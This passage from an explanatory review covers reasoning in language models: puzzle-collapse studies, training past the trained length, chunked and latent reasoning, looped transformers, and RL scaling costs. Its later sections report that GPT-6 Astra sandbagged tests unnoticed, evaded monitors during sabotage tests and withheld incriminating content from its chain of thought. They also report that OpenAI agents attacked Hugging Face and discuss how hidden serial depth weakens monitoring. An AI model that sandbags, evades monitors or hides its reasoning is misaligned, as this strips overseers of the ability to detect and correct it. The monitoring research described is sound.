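| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that the models follow the right plan for many moves before they go wrong, so they know the method but fail to carry it out. This would also explain why supplying the method made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues respond that the same thing happened on the checkers puzzle, whose solution is probably less familiar to the models.

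The arithmetic can't explain everything, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. It also made its first Hanoi mistake after move 100 with 10 discs, but before move 50 with 12. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training, since examples seem to be scarce on the web.

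### Token limits and impossible puzzles

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three, so the models had been scored zero on impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles from a revised version of their paper, but the result changed little because most models already failed with three pairs.

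Lawsen also argued that the models had too few tokens to write out their answers. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 discs but not 13. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger sizes here too. But most models had collapsed before nine discs, as Lawsen acknowledges in a corrected version. With eight discs, the first wrong move came at about move 40 of 255, long before the token limit could matter.

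Some models may have cut their answers short without needing to. In one output Lawsen cites, the model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. This could explain why chains became shorter on the largest puzzles, but it doesn't explain wrong moves near the start.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random token sampling caused the collapse. They had DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, and it failed at eight discs. With ordinary sampling, it had solved the eight-disc puzzle 18.2% of the time and failed at nine discs.

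Lawsen asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, rather than list all 32,767 moves themselves. They nearly always got it right, though in only a small number of trials. The result supports the view that the models knew the method. But the computer running the program does the serial work, so the test can't show how many steps a model can carry out in its own chain of thought.

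Commentators disagreed about what the original results meant. Communications of the ACM's *A knockout blow for LLMs* argued from them that such models are very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence, but conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight discs. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* objected that researchers often overlook mundane explanations in favour of the hypothesis they are testing. The Decoder reports that a Spanish group repeated and extended the key experiments, largely confirming the observations but disputing their interpretation. The decline on larger puzzles is therefore fairly well established, at least for the models of 2025, but this alone does not show why the models fail.

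### Puzzle tests in 2026

Newer models still fail when the puzzles become large enough. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. A program checked the solutions and accepted only fully valid ones. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but often fell by more than half beyond some size. Longer chains did not reliably improve accuracy.

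Utsho and colleagues argue that a model with real algorithmic reasoning would lose accuracy gradually as problems grow, so a sharp drop points to shallow pattern matching. Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi undermines this test. It gives the chance of success as pⁿ, where p is the chance of getting each move right and n is the number of moves, so accuracy would drop sharply even for a model that applies the right method with a small, constant error rate. They also define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, but any declining curve has such a point, even a gradual one. The paper also lists parameter counts for commercial models whose makers have not published them, which is another reason to read it with some caution. Models newer than GPT-5 Pro may last longer before they fail.

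Long chains can also stop making progress. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was asked to move 18 discs under an extra rule that set the number of moves for each disc by the Fibonacci sequence. The puzzle is impossible because the rule allows 6,764 moves in all, while 18 discs need at least 262,143. The model wrote that the puzzle might be impossible, but then questioned this and kept repeating the same sentence about missing a key insight. The formula for independent errors doesn't cover this kind of failure, in which the model makes no new mistake but also makes no progress.

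### Improving past the trained length

A model that can find and fix its mistakes should benefit from more tokens, but many models stop benefiting soon after they pass the length they were trained on. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested several open models on the 2025 AIME and found almost no gain from raising the token limit from 16,000 to 32,000.

Some researchers argue that a model has to learn to explore, by trying an approach, checking the result and trying again if it is wrong. If each attempt has an 80% chance of failing and the model can always tell whether an answer is correct, it succeeds within five attempts 67% of the time and within ten 89% of the time. A less reliable check limits this improvement. If the model accepts one in five wrong answers, its accuracy cannot exceed 56%, however many attempts it makes, because it will often stop at a wrong answer before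 reaching a correct one.

Setlur and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B on two tasks. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, and checking an equation is much easier than finding one. After training with limits of about 500 to 1,000 tokens, the model kept improving when allowed 8 to 16 times as many tokens. In multiplication of long numbers, the model rarely checked its work, and 16 times as many tokens raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on worked multiplications that included checks, and after reinforcement learning, this version improved with longer chains.

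Learning from wrong answers also mattered, because it discourages the model from stopping where those answers stopped. When the researchers left this out of the training on Countdown, the number of checks and the length of the chains levelled off.

The token limit during training has to suit the difficulty of the problems. Training on hard problems with an 8,000-token limit made the model answer too early, because the limit cut off long chains that might have succeeded. Starting with a 16,000-token limit made learning less efficient. The e3 method therefore trains on easy problems with an 8,000-token limit, then on harder ones with a 16,000-token limit. The table shows the effect on Qwen3-1.7B, which was already a reasoning model. HMMT is another mathematics competition.

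| | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.5% | 65.2% | 22.2% | 54.9% |
| After e3 | 43.8% | 67.2% | 24.7% | 56.1% |

The trained model kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, twice its training limit. Setlur and colleagues say that it also discovered new solutions, but the evidence is weak because pass@32 on the AIME rose by less than one problem out of 30. The main benefit was therefore greater reliability on problems that the model could already sometimes solve.

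### Reasoning in chunks

Very long chains are expensive because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a chain roughly quadruples the work of attention. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, avoid this by deleting most of the chain while the model is still reasoning. Their method, Delethink, works as follows:

1. The model reasons as usual for up to 8,000 tokens.
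2. The software clears the text, keeping the question, the first hundred or so tokens of the chain, which may contain a plan, and the last 4,000 tokens.
3. The model continues from there for up to 4,000 more tokens, and the software clears the text again.

After five chunks, the model has written up to 24,000 tokens without ever having much more than 8,000 in its context. An earlier method, InftyThink, trained models to write a summary at each break. Delethink has no separate summary, so the model has to learn, from an outcome reward alone, to keep whatever it needs in the last 4,000 tokens of each chunk.

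In an ordinary chain of 96,000 tokens, attention compares about 4.6 billion pairs of tokens. Delethink divides the same chain into 23 chunks with about 32 million pairs each, or 0.74 billion in total. The overall reduction in computation is smaller because the rest of the network does at least as much work as before. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with chains averaging about 96,000 tokens would take the equivalent of 27 months on one Nvidia H100 chip with ordinary chains and 7 months with Delethink. Below about 32,000 tokens, Delethink can be slower because the model processes the carried-over text twice.

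When R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was trained with a limit of 24,000 tokens, Delethink matched or slightly beat ordinary training on competition mathematics, science questions and programming. On mathematics, a version trained with a limit of only 8,000 tokens scored about 5.5 percentage points lower than the Delethink model, so the Delethink model was using the later chunks.

The difference was greater past the training limit. The model with ordinary chains stopped improving at about 24,000 tokens, while the Delethink model kept improving up to 128,000. It needed up to 140,000 tokens to solve some 2025 AIME problems. Another 150 training steps with a limit of 96,000 tokens brought its accuracy on the 2024 AIME to 49%, with chains averaging 36,000 tokens.

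One likely reason is that the Delethink model never reads a longer text than it did in training, however long the chain becomes. Deleting old text may also help by removing old mistakes, as it did for the running totals.

Aghajohari and colleagues lacked the resources to train larger models, so they tested the procedure on two without further training. With 16,000-token chunks, Qwen3-30B-A3B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all their usual accuracy. This suggests that existing chains of thought often restate the information needed for the next steps.

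Chunking suits problems like the five cups, where each step needs only the latest arrangement. It suits crosswords less well, because the solver must remember every word already in the grid, which may not all fit in the carried-over text. When the researchers tested crosswords to expose this weakness, the untrained models remained competitive but showed clear limits.

*LEAD* (2026) examines the extreme case, in which the model sees only the current state of a puzzle and writes one move and the resulting state. It compares this with solving the whole puzzle in a single text, using the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle and giving the model the best strategy each time. Working one step at a time hides old mistakes from the model, but it also removes the record the model would need to find and repair them. If the model writes down a wrong state that still looks legal, it cannot detect the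 error at the next step.

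## Serial reasoning inside the network instead of in text

In all the methods described so far, intermediate results return to the bottom of the network as written tokens, each carrying at most about 17 bits. Latent reasoning keeps these results in the network's activations instead. A model can do this by feeding the last layer's output back in as the next input, or by running the same layers several times before writing a token. Both methods add serial depth without adding text, so people have less to read if they want to follow the reasoning.

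### Feeding vectors back in

Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced the first method, Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), in 2024. After an ordinary model reads the cafeteria problem (23 − 20 + 6), its last layer outputs a vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers. The software uses this vector to pick the token "3", then gives the vector that stands for "3" to the first layer at the next position.

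Coconut feeds a vector into the next position instead of a token. In the version that *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) analyses, this vector is the last layer's output itself. The second pass can then add 6 to a result that the model never wrote down. After some number of these latent steps, the model resumes producing tokens and writes "9".

A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can store 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as a token. A model probably uses only a small part of this capacity, but the extra room can matter. Xu and Sato cite earlier findings that Coconut can explore several lines of reasoning at once, whereas a written token usually commits the model to one. Tokens have the advantage of removing small errors. When the model writes down "3", a small error in the vector disappears, but in Coconut it carries over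 into the next step.

Coconut reduces the text a model writes but makes training slower. When a model trains on a written solution, every token is available in advance, so the model can process all the positions in parallel. In Coconut, the input to the tenth latent step doesn't exist until the ninth has finished, so the steps have to run one after another even in training.

Pretraining also gives the model no examples of latent reasoning steps, because people don't write in vectors. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives this as the reason developers don't let models reason all the way to an answer without text. Models can use a chain of thought partly because their training data contains so much human reasoning.

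On the other hand, vectors could make credit assignment easier. Training adjusts a network by calculating gradients, which show how a small change in each number would affect the result. Picking a token interrupts this calculation, so reinforcement learning has to estimate from many attempts which tokens helped. Coconut's latent steps don't interrupt it, so training can calculate directly how the third step, for example, affected the answer. But with ten latent steps in a 50-layer network, the gradients have to pass back through 500 layers, and they can shrink or grow out of control along the way. GRPO also can't be applied to latent steps without changes, because it compares the probabilities of tokens, and a vector calculated without randomness has no probability to compare.

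### Running the same layers again

The second method is recurrent depth, and a network that uses it is called a looped transformer. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer network that runs layers 2 and 3 three times. The vector for the latest token goes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so four stored layers provide a depth of eight. Layer 4 produces the probabilities for the next token, which then starts at layer 1 as usual.

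Looping suits problems that repeat one operation, such as tracking the five cups, where each loop could carry out one round of pairing shuffles.

The method saves memory by using fewer parameters, but each extra loop takes as much computation as the same number of separate layers. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. Its results on reasoning benchmarks improved with more loops, up to the amount of computation used by a 50-billion-parameter model. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), reports that the model matched the performance of one with 50 billion parameters, but the figure refers only to computation.

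凤凰网 also cites a 2025 Google paper in which a network of k layers, looped L times, performed nearly as well as an ordinary network of k × L layers on many reasoning tasks. Looping is likely to help less on tasks that depend on knowledge. As Astral Codex Ten points out, a new layer gives the network more room to store what it has learned, while a repeated layer only applies the same knowledge again.

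Training a looped model is easier than training Coconut in that it can still process all the positions of a text in parallel and needs no worked examples of reasoning. But the repeated layers must perform several functions with the same parameters. In the four-layer example, layer 3 must produce a vector that works as input for both layer 2 and layer 4, and any change to layer 3 affects all three runs. Small distortions can also build up from one loop to the next. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* predicts that beyond some number of loops, further processing of the same token would stop helping.

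Looping also uses computation that could go to a longer chain of thought. Suppose a model has enough computation to run 100,000 layers. With 100 layers per token it can write 1,000 tokens, and with 200 layers per token it can write 500. The maximum serial depth is the same in both cases if we ignore the cost of attention. The looped model does more work between tokens, so it doesn't have to compress its results into words as often, and it spends fewer passes on tokens such as "so" that advance the calculation very little. It also leaves half as many tokens to read.

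### What theory says about text and latent steps

Xu and Sato compare the two kinds of reasoning by treating a problem as a network of small calculations, which has a size and a depth like a circuit. A chain of thought can solve the problem in a number of steps proportional to the size, much as in Li and colleagues' construction. Xu and Sato prove that Coconut or a looped transformer can solve it in a number of steps proportional to the depth.

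Adding the eight primes from the earlier example takes seven steps in a written chain. A looped transformer can do four of the additions in the first loop, two in the second and one in the third, because its vectors can hold several results at once.

This speed can require a much larger network. In Xu and Sato's construction for text, the network only has to be large enough to do one calculation at a time. In the latent construction, the network's size also grows with the number of calculations in the whole problem, so a problem with a million calculations could need a network up to a million times as large. The proofs also allow a different network for each input length.

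Xu and Sato then compare the two methods when the number of steps grows slowly, as a power of log n, where n is the length of the input. With (log n)^k loops, latent reasoning can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, which are those solvable by majority-gate circuits whose depth grows like (log n)^k. A chain of thought with the same number of tokens can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹.

Their proof for text builds on the result from Li and colleagues that a chain of about log n tokens adds no computational power to a circuit of fixed depth. If n is a million, log n is about 20 and its square is about 400. A chain of 400 tokens splits into 20 blocks of 20, and each block collapses into a circuit of fixed depth. The chain is therefore equivalent to only 20 such circuits in a row, while 400 loops run the network 400 times in a row. These numbers only illustrate the argument, since the theorem describes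 what happens as n grows without limit. The theorem also relies on the unproved assumption that TCᵏ is larger than TCᵏ⁻¹.

Latent reasoning's advantage comes from doing calculations in parallel. If each calculation in a problem needs the result of the one before, the problem's size and depth are the same, and latent reasoning needs about as many steps as text does. With enough steps, both methods can solve every problem in P. So the theorem doesn't show that latent reasoning would help with the problems that Liu and colleagues call inherently serial, except by carrying more information from step to step.

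Reasoning in text still has an advantage in approximate counting. Suppose 20 pairs of people in a group are willing to work together, and we want to know how many sets of these pairs include nobody twice. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets. If 12 out of 1,000 random sets include nobody twice, the answer is probably near 12,600. In larger groups, such sets become too rare to find this way, so practical methods build up the estimate in stages, but they still depend on random samples.

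Xu and Sato prove that a model that picks its tokens at random can use its chain of thought to reliably estimate the answers to some counting problems that latent reasoning can't solve exactly. They also prove that a chain of thought can sample from some probability distributions that latent reasoning can't produce. Both results compare text with a latent model that has no source of randomness, so the advantage comes from random sampling more than from the use of text, and a latent model with added randomness might share it.

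### Redwood's measure of hidden depth

Latent reasoning increases opaque serial depth, the longest computation between readable steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left it to judgement which steps count as readable, but Redwood Research published a version of the measure in 2026 with fixed rules for this, called NLS depth. The abbreviation comes from "natural-language-rooted", Redwood's term for outputs that meet these conditions:

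- The model first learned to produce the outputs by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Virtually every possible output got its meaning from that training. Coconut's vectors fail this condition.
- Developers have not changed the model so that its tokens stand for something else, such as an encoding of its internal states.
- Training does not pass gradients back through the outputs. Redwood worries that gradients would reshape them in whatever way helps the next layers, with nothing to keep their meaning understandable.

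The rules concern how developers build and train a model, and nobody has to read its output, so a developer can calculate NLS depth before training begins. But a chain still counts as readable even if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish, so Redwood recommends using the measure alongside tests of how well people can monitor a model.

For a standard transformer, NLS depth is roughly

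number of layers × (4 × log₂ of the vector length + log₂ of the text length + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. A network with 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600. The table shows how this changes with latent reasoning.

| Design | NLS depth |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought in text, of any length up to the limit | 8,600 |
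| The same, but with 50 of the layers run three times | 17,200 |
| 1,000 latent steps in a row, as in Coconut | 8,600,000 |

The first figure would also apply to a group of agents that exchange messages or save notes in ordinary text. If they shared vectors instead, the depth would depend on the longest chain of vectors passed between them.

According to Redwood, no open reasoning model has an NLS depth above 17,000. A looped model can stay within this range, since running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as 120 separate layers. But depth in ordinary transformers has grown so slowly that even doubling it with loops would equal years of normal growth.

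NLS depth is a flawed measure. Redwood thinks the high figure for the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro is misleading because it comes from long sequences of operations that involve very little computation. The measure also hardly changes if models that already loop many times switch from exchanging text to exchanging vectors, a switch Redwood would find worrying.

### When loops share a cache

The calculation for looped models assumes that each new token starts again from the text. Whether it does depends on the key-value cache, which stores numbers from each layer at each position so that attention can use them without recalculating them for every new token. In an ordinary transformer, a layer reads only what the same layer stored at earlier positions, which never includes results from higher layers.

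A looped transformer with ten loops normally needs ten sets of stored numbers for each repeated layer. Geiping and colleagues describe a way to save memory by having loops share these sets. If there is room for only five sets, the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored, the seventh overwrites the second, and so on.

When the model starts on the next token, its first loop reads the numbers that the sixth loop stored for the previous token, rather than those from the first loop. It therefore starts with a result that has already gone through about five loops. By its sixth loop, it has added about five more, and the token after that can use the result in turn. Geiping and colleagues note that this sharing makes the computation deeper than the number of loops.

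Opaque serial depth can then grow with the length of the text, even though no token gets more than ten loops. If the repeated block has ten layers, each token adds about 50 layers to the path, so 1,000 tokens allow a path of about 50,000 layers that never passes through the written words. The computation needs those tokens, but they could be meaningless filler.

This path is possible, but a model would have to learn to use it. The model may get little practice, because training usually processes all the positions together, so the later loops for one token have not finished when the next token begins. Still, a limit on loops per token doesn't necessarily limit hidden reasoning across a whole text.

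### Reports about GPT-6 Astra

People mostly discussed looped transformers as a research idea until September 2026. On 1 September, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model used recurrent depth. The article, which *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes at length, relied on a person with knowledge of Astra's development. It said that the technique improved the model's answers but would make such models reveal less of their thinking, though this was not necessarily a significant problem with Astra itself.

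Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the reporting was confused. He said the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* points out that he did not deny the use of recurrent depth. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, treats its use as established. He writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

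Other comments from OpenAI make this harder to interpret. Tomek Korbak, who works on alignment there, wrote that the day a leading developer trained a large recurrent language model would be one of the darkest of the AI era, and that it had not come. He may have meant a model that passes its internal state from token to token, as Coconut does, in which case his statement would not rule out a model that runs a few loops within each forward pass. According to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026), OpenAI also rejected any suggestion that Astra was moving towards "neuralese", an informal name for reasoning in vectors instead of language.

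Some news coverage blurred this distinction. In *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts*, Chivers (2026) introduced neuralese while explaining the model, but neither The Information's report nor OpenAI's reply supports the idea that Astra had replaced its written reasoning.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's training in general terms but not its architecture. Pachocki said OpenAI would share more details later, but as of December 2026 it does not seem to have done so. The claim that the model uses recurrent depth therefore comes from a credible report, which OpenAI has not denied. The limit on depth is OpenAI's own claim, and outsiders can't check it.

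The limit is also hard to quantify. Astral Codex Ten guesses, purely for illustration, that GPT-4 had 120 layers and Astra has the equivalent of 180. With those numbers, looping would give Astra no more hidden depth than an ordinary network with somewhat more layers than GPT-4. But Pachocki did not say whether he was counting the depth for one token or for a whole text, and with a shared cache these could be very different.

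### Why Astra became harder to monitor

OpenAI has confirmed that Astra's chain of thought is less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told it to underperform on tests without being noticed, it succeeded. It also sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage.

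Astra still seems to need visible reasoning for difficult work. OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* describes a test in which the model tried to solve extra mathematics problems without alerting a monitor. Astra could solve the problems, but a monitor looking for unrelated mathematics always detected the extra work.

However, Astra can do more without a chain of thought. According to the same post, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra had a time horizon of about 30 minutes on mathematics when it could not reason in text. Ward and colleagues had estimated about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, and their central trend reached 30 minutes only after 2030. The two tests used different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The institute also warned that Astra might have seen some of the questions in the institute's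 test during training.

We would expect a jump like this from a deeper network, but better pretraining could also cause it. Korbak attributes the loss of monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to a change in architecture or direct training pressure on the chain. As evidence, he reports that control over the chain increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. He also found that, across several generations of models, this control correlated closely with what they could do without a chain.

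The correlation doesn't rule out looping, because extra depth would itself make a model more capable without a chain of thought. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that the decline is too large to be explained by general growth in capabilities, and suggests that something else changed, possibly including the architecture. Redwood says that the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

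Raschka defends looping, arguing that reusing layers adds computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and does not suppress a model's written reasoning. The model may then need fewer reasoning tokens, just as a larger model may need fewer than a smaller one. If he is right, almost any improvement in what a model can do per token will cause some loss of readable reasoning, and a ban on looping would only slow that loss. OpenAI could test how much looping contributed by training otherwise identical models with and without it, but it has not published such a comparison.

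### The worry about precedent

Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra than about what other companies would do next. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. A year earlier, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had jointly argued that developers should preserve their ability to monitor chains of thought. Investigators had relied heavily on the chains of thought of OpenAI's agents to work out why they attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

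Pachocki's reply changed some minds. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, had called the news very bad if true, but after the reply he said the increase in opaque serial depth seemed minor. He still urged companies to go no further until researchers had much better tools for aligning and understanding models.

Astral Codex Ten presents the argument that repeating a model's layers a few times is harmless. Developers have been adding layers for years, from 48 in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3, and nobody objected. Monitoring depends on the total depth between tokens, regardless of whether the layers are new or repeated.

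Critics answer that looping makes further increases much easier. Doubling the number of ordinary layers requires storing and training many more parameters, while a looped model can run the same parameters more times. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, warned that OpenAI would now be able to increase recurrence massively. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* adds that if greater depth works better, companies will find it hard to hold back on their own. This worry depends on how far looping scales. If extra loops soon stop helping, as *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* expects, looping would reach its limit well before text became unnecessary.

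OpenAI has said it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo notes that it has not defined the limit. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model evaded chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra did in some tests. Monitors that could see both its chain of thought and its actions still caught particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

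## What more training and longer thinking each buy

As long as models do most of their reasoning in text, developers can put more computation into it in two ways. They can give a model more reinforcement learning, which uses the extra computation once, during training, or let it write longer chains, which uses extra computation every time someone runs the model. The effects are hard to separate because reinforcement learning improves a model's answers at a given chain length and also teaches it to write much longer chains.

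### Gains at a fixed length

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, used public data on two Anthropic models to estimate how much improvement came from training and how much from longer chains of thought. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was Anthropic's first reasoning model, and Ord assumed that Anthropic had trained it from the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's accuracy against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through the points. The gain from training alone is the gap between Sonnet 3.5's score and the line at Sonnet 3.5's chain length. The rest of the improvement comes from longer chains.

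| Benchmark | Gain at the older model's length | Further gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest chains were about 30 times as long as the older model's. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier attributed about half the gain to training and half to longer thinking. They measured the effect of training by turning off Sonnet 3.7's thinking. Even then, the model wrote about twice as much as the older one, so their figure for training included some benefit from length.

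Epoch AI has pointed out that models such as the original GPT-4 soon stopped improving when users simply asked them to think for longer. Most of the 28 points on MATH therefore needed both the training and the extra tokens, so Ord's split doesn't mean that Anthropic could have skipped the training and let the older model write more. The split also comes from data on one early reasoning model and may differ for later ones.

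The effect of more training may depend partly on what developers reward. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a penalty on thinking time. On the AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer. It then learned to do more with each token, solving problems with far fewer of them. After that, its chains lengthened again and its accuracy rose further.

### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

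*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares the slopes of OpenAI's two charts for o1, one for reinforcement learning and one for inference compute. Both charts have a logarithmic horizontal axis that spans a factor of about 100.

1. With 100 times more inference compute, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase.
2. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase.
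3. The second slope is about half the first, so reinforcement learning needs about twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold increases in inference compute but about four in reinforcement learning, a factor of 10,000.

As a rule of thumb,

increase in reinforcement learning ≈ (increase in inference compute)²

Ord checks this against a later OpenAI chart covering the training of o1 and its successor, o3. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as the compute for reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold. The rule also implies that ten times more reinforcement learning improves accuracy about as much as three times more inference. The finished models fit this, since o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and reached the same scores at about a third of the inference cost.

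The inference slope is fairly common. Sonnet 3.7 had almost the same slope on a version of the AIME, as did several OpenAI models on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Ord notes that in other cases accuracy levels off below 80% or rises at a different, often slower, rate.

He also makes a rougher comparison with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that matching such a step would take about 1,000 times more inference compute. By the rule above, it would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

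### What a tenfold increase costs

Poor returns from reinforcement learning matter little while it is a small part of the total training cost. The table shows how that total changes when a developer does ten times more reinforcement learning, with the cost of pretraining set to 1.

| Reinforcement learning before the increase | Total before | Total after | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
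| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 |

Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. If that step raised the cost of training by a tenth and helped as much as tripling the number of reasoning tokens, it was good value, because tripling the tokens would have tripled the cost of serving every user. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, the same improvement multiplies the cost of training by 5.5.

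*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, near the top of the table. xAI may have reached the third row by July 2025, when it showed a chart in which Grok 4's reinforcement learning used about as much compute as its pretraining. Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He estimated that developers had scaled up reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase would multiply that total by hundreds of thousands.

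The third row could still be worth paying for, especially if the model is heavily used. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training a model, half of it on reinforcement learning, and $3 billion on running it (inference). Ten times more reinforcement learning would cost an extra $4.5 billion, while tripling inference would cost an extra $6 billion. If the company spent only $1 billion on inference, tripling it would cost an extra $2 billion, much less than the extra training.

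### Testing the estimate

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) raises several objections to the 10,000-fold figure. One is that OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes of the o1 charts. This objection is now much weaker, because Ord found another version of the charts with relative numbers that confirm the factor of 100. OpenAI has not given the absolute amounts of compute, but the slopes don't depend on them.

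Values read off a chart are imprecise. If they are exact and accuracy rises in a straight line, the first chart's rise from 33% to 66% implies a factor of about 4,300 for going from 20% to 80%, and the later chart implies about 7,400. Accuracy can't rise in a straight line forever, since it stops at 100%. Fitting an S-shaped logistic curve to the same endpoints gives about 11,000 for the first chart and 4,500 for the second. The figure therefore fits these two charts to within a factor of about two.

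It is much less secure as a general law, because a small change in slope greatly changes the factor. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised accuracy by twice as much, the factor would fall from 10,000 to about 100. Epoch AI points out that the best method tested by Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning when it was a tiny part of the budget, and methods and training problems have probably improved since.

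The evidence also comes mostly from one company and one mathematics exam. Ord adds that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on programming and science benchmarks. That would fit a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning for GPT-5, but OpenAI has not said how much it had, and the two models may differ in many other ways.

An exchange rate between training and inference also makes sense only for problems that a model can solve with more of either. According to Epoch AI, more reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference. Epoch AI agrees with Ord, however, that these harder tasks often need more steps, and that reinforcement learning does not seem to fit more steps into each forward pass. The new abilities therefore come with longer chains of thought and a higher cost per use.

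### S-shaped curves

Khatri and colleagues studied the returns to reinforcement learning directly, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 answers to each. They then fitted the results to this curve:

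accuracy = start + (A − start) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The final method, ScaleRL, had a C_mid of 2,542 GPU-hours and a B of 1.92 at an ordinary batch size. After 10,000 GPU-hours, the model would therefore have made 93% of its total gain, and ten times more compute would add only the remaining 7%.

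The curves predicted later results well. In the longest run, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the next 50,000 followed it closely. The curve put the ceiling on accuracy at 64.5%, close to where the run levelled off. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted from the same data that accuracy would eventually reach 100%.

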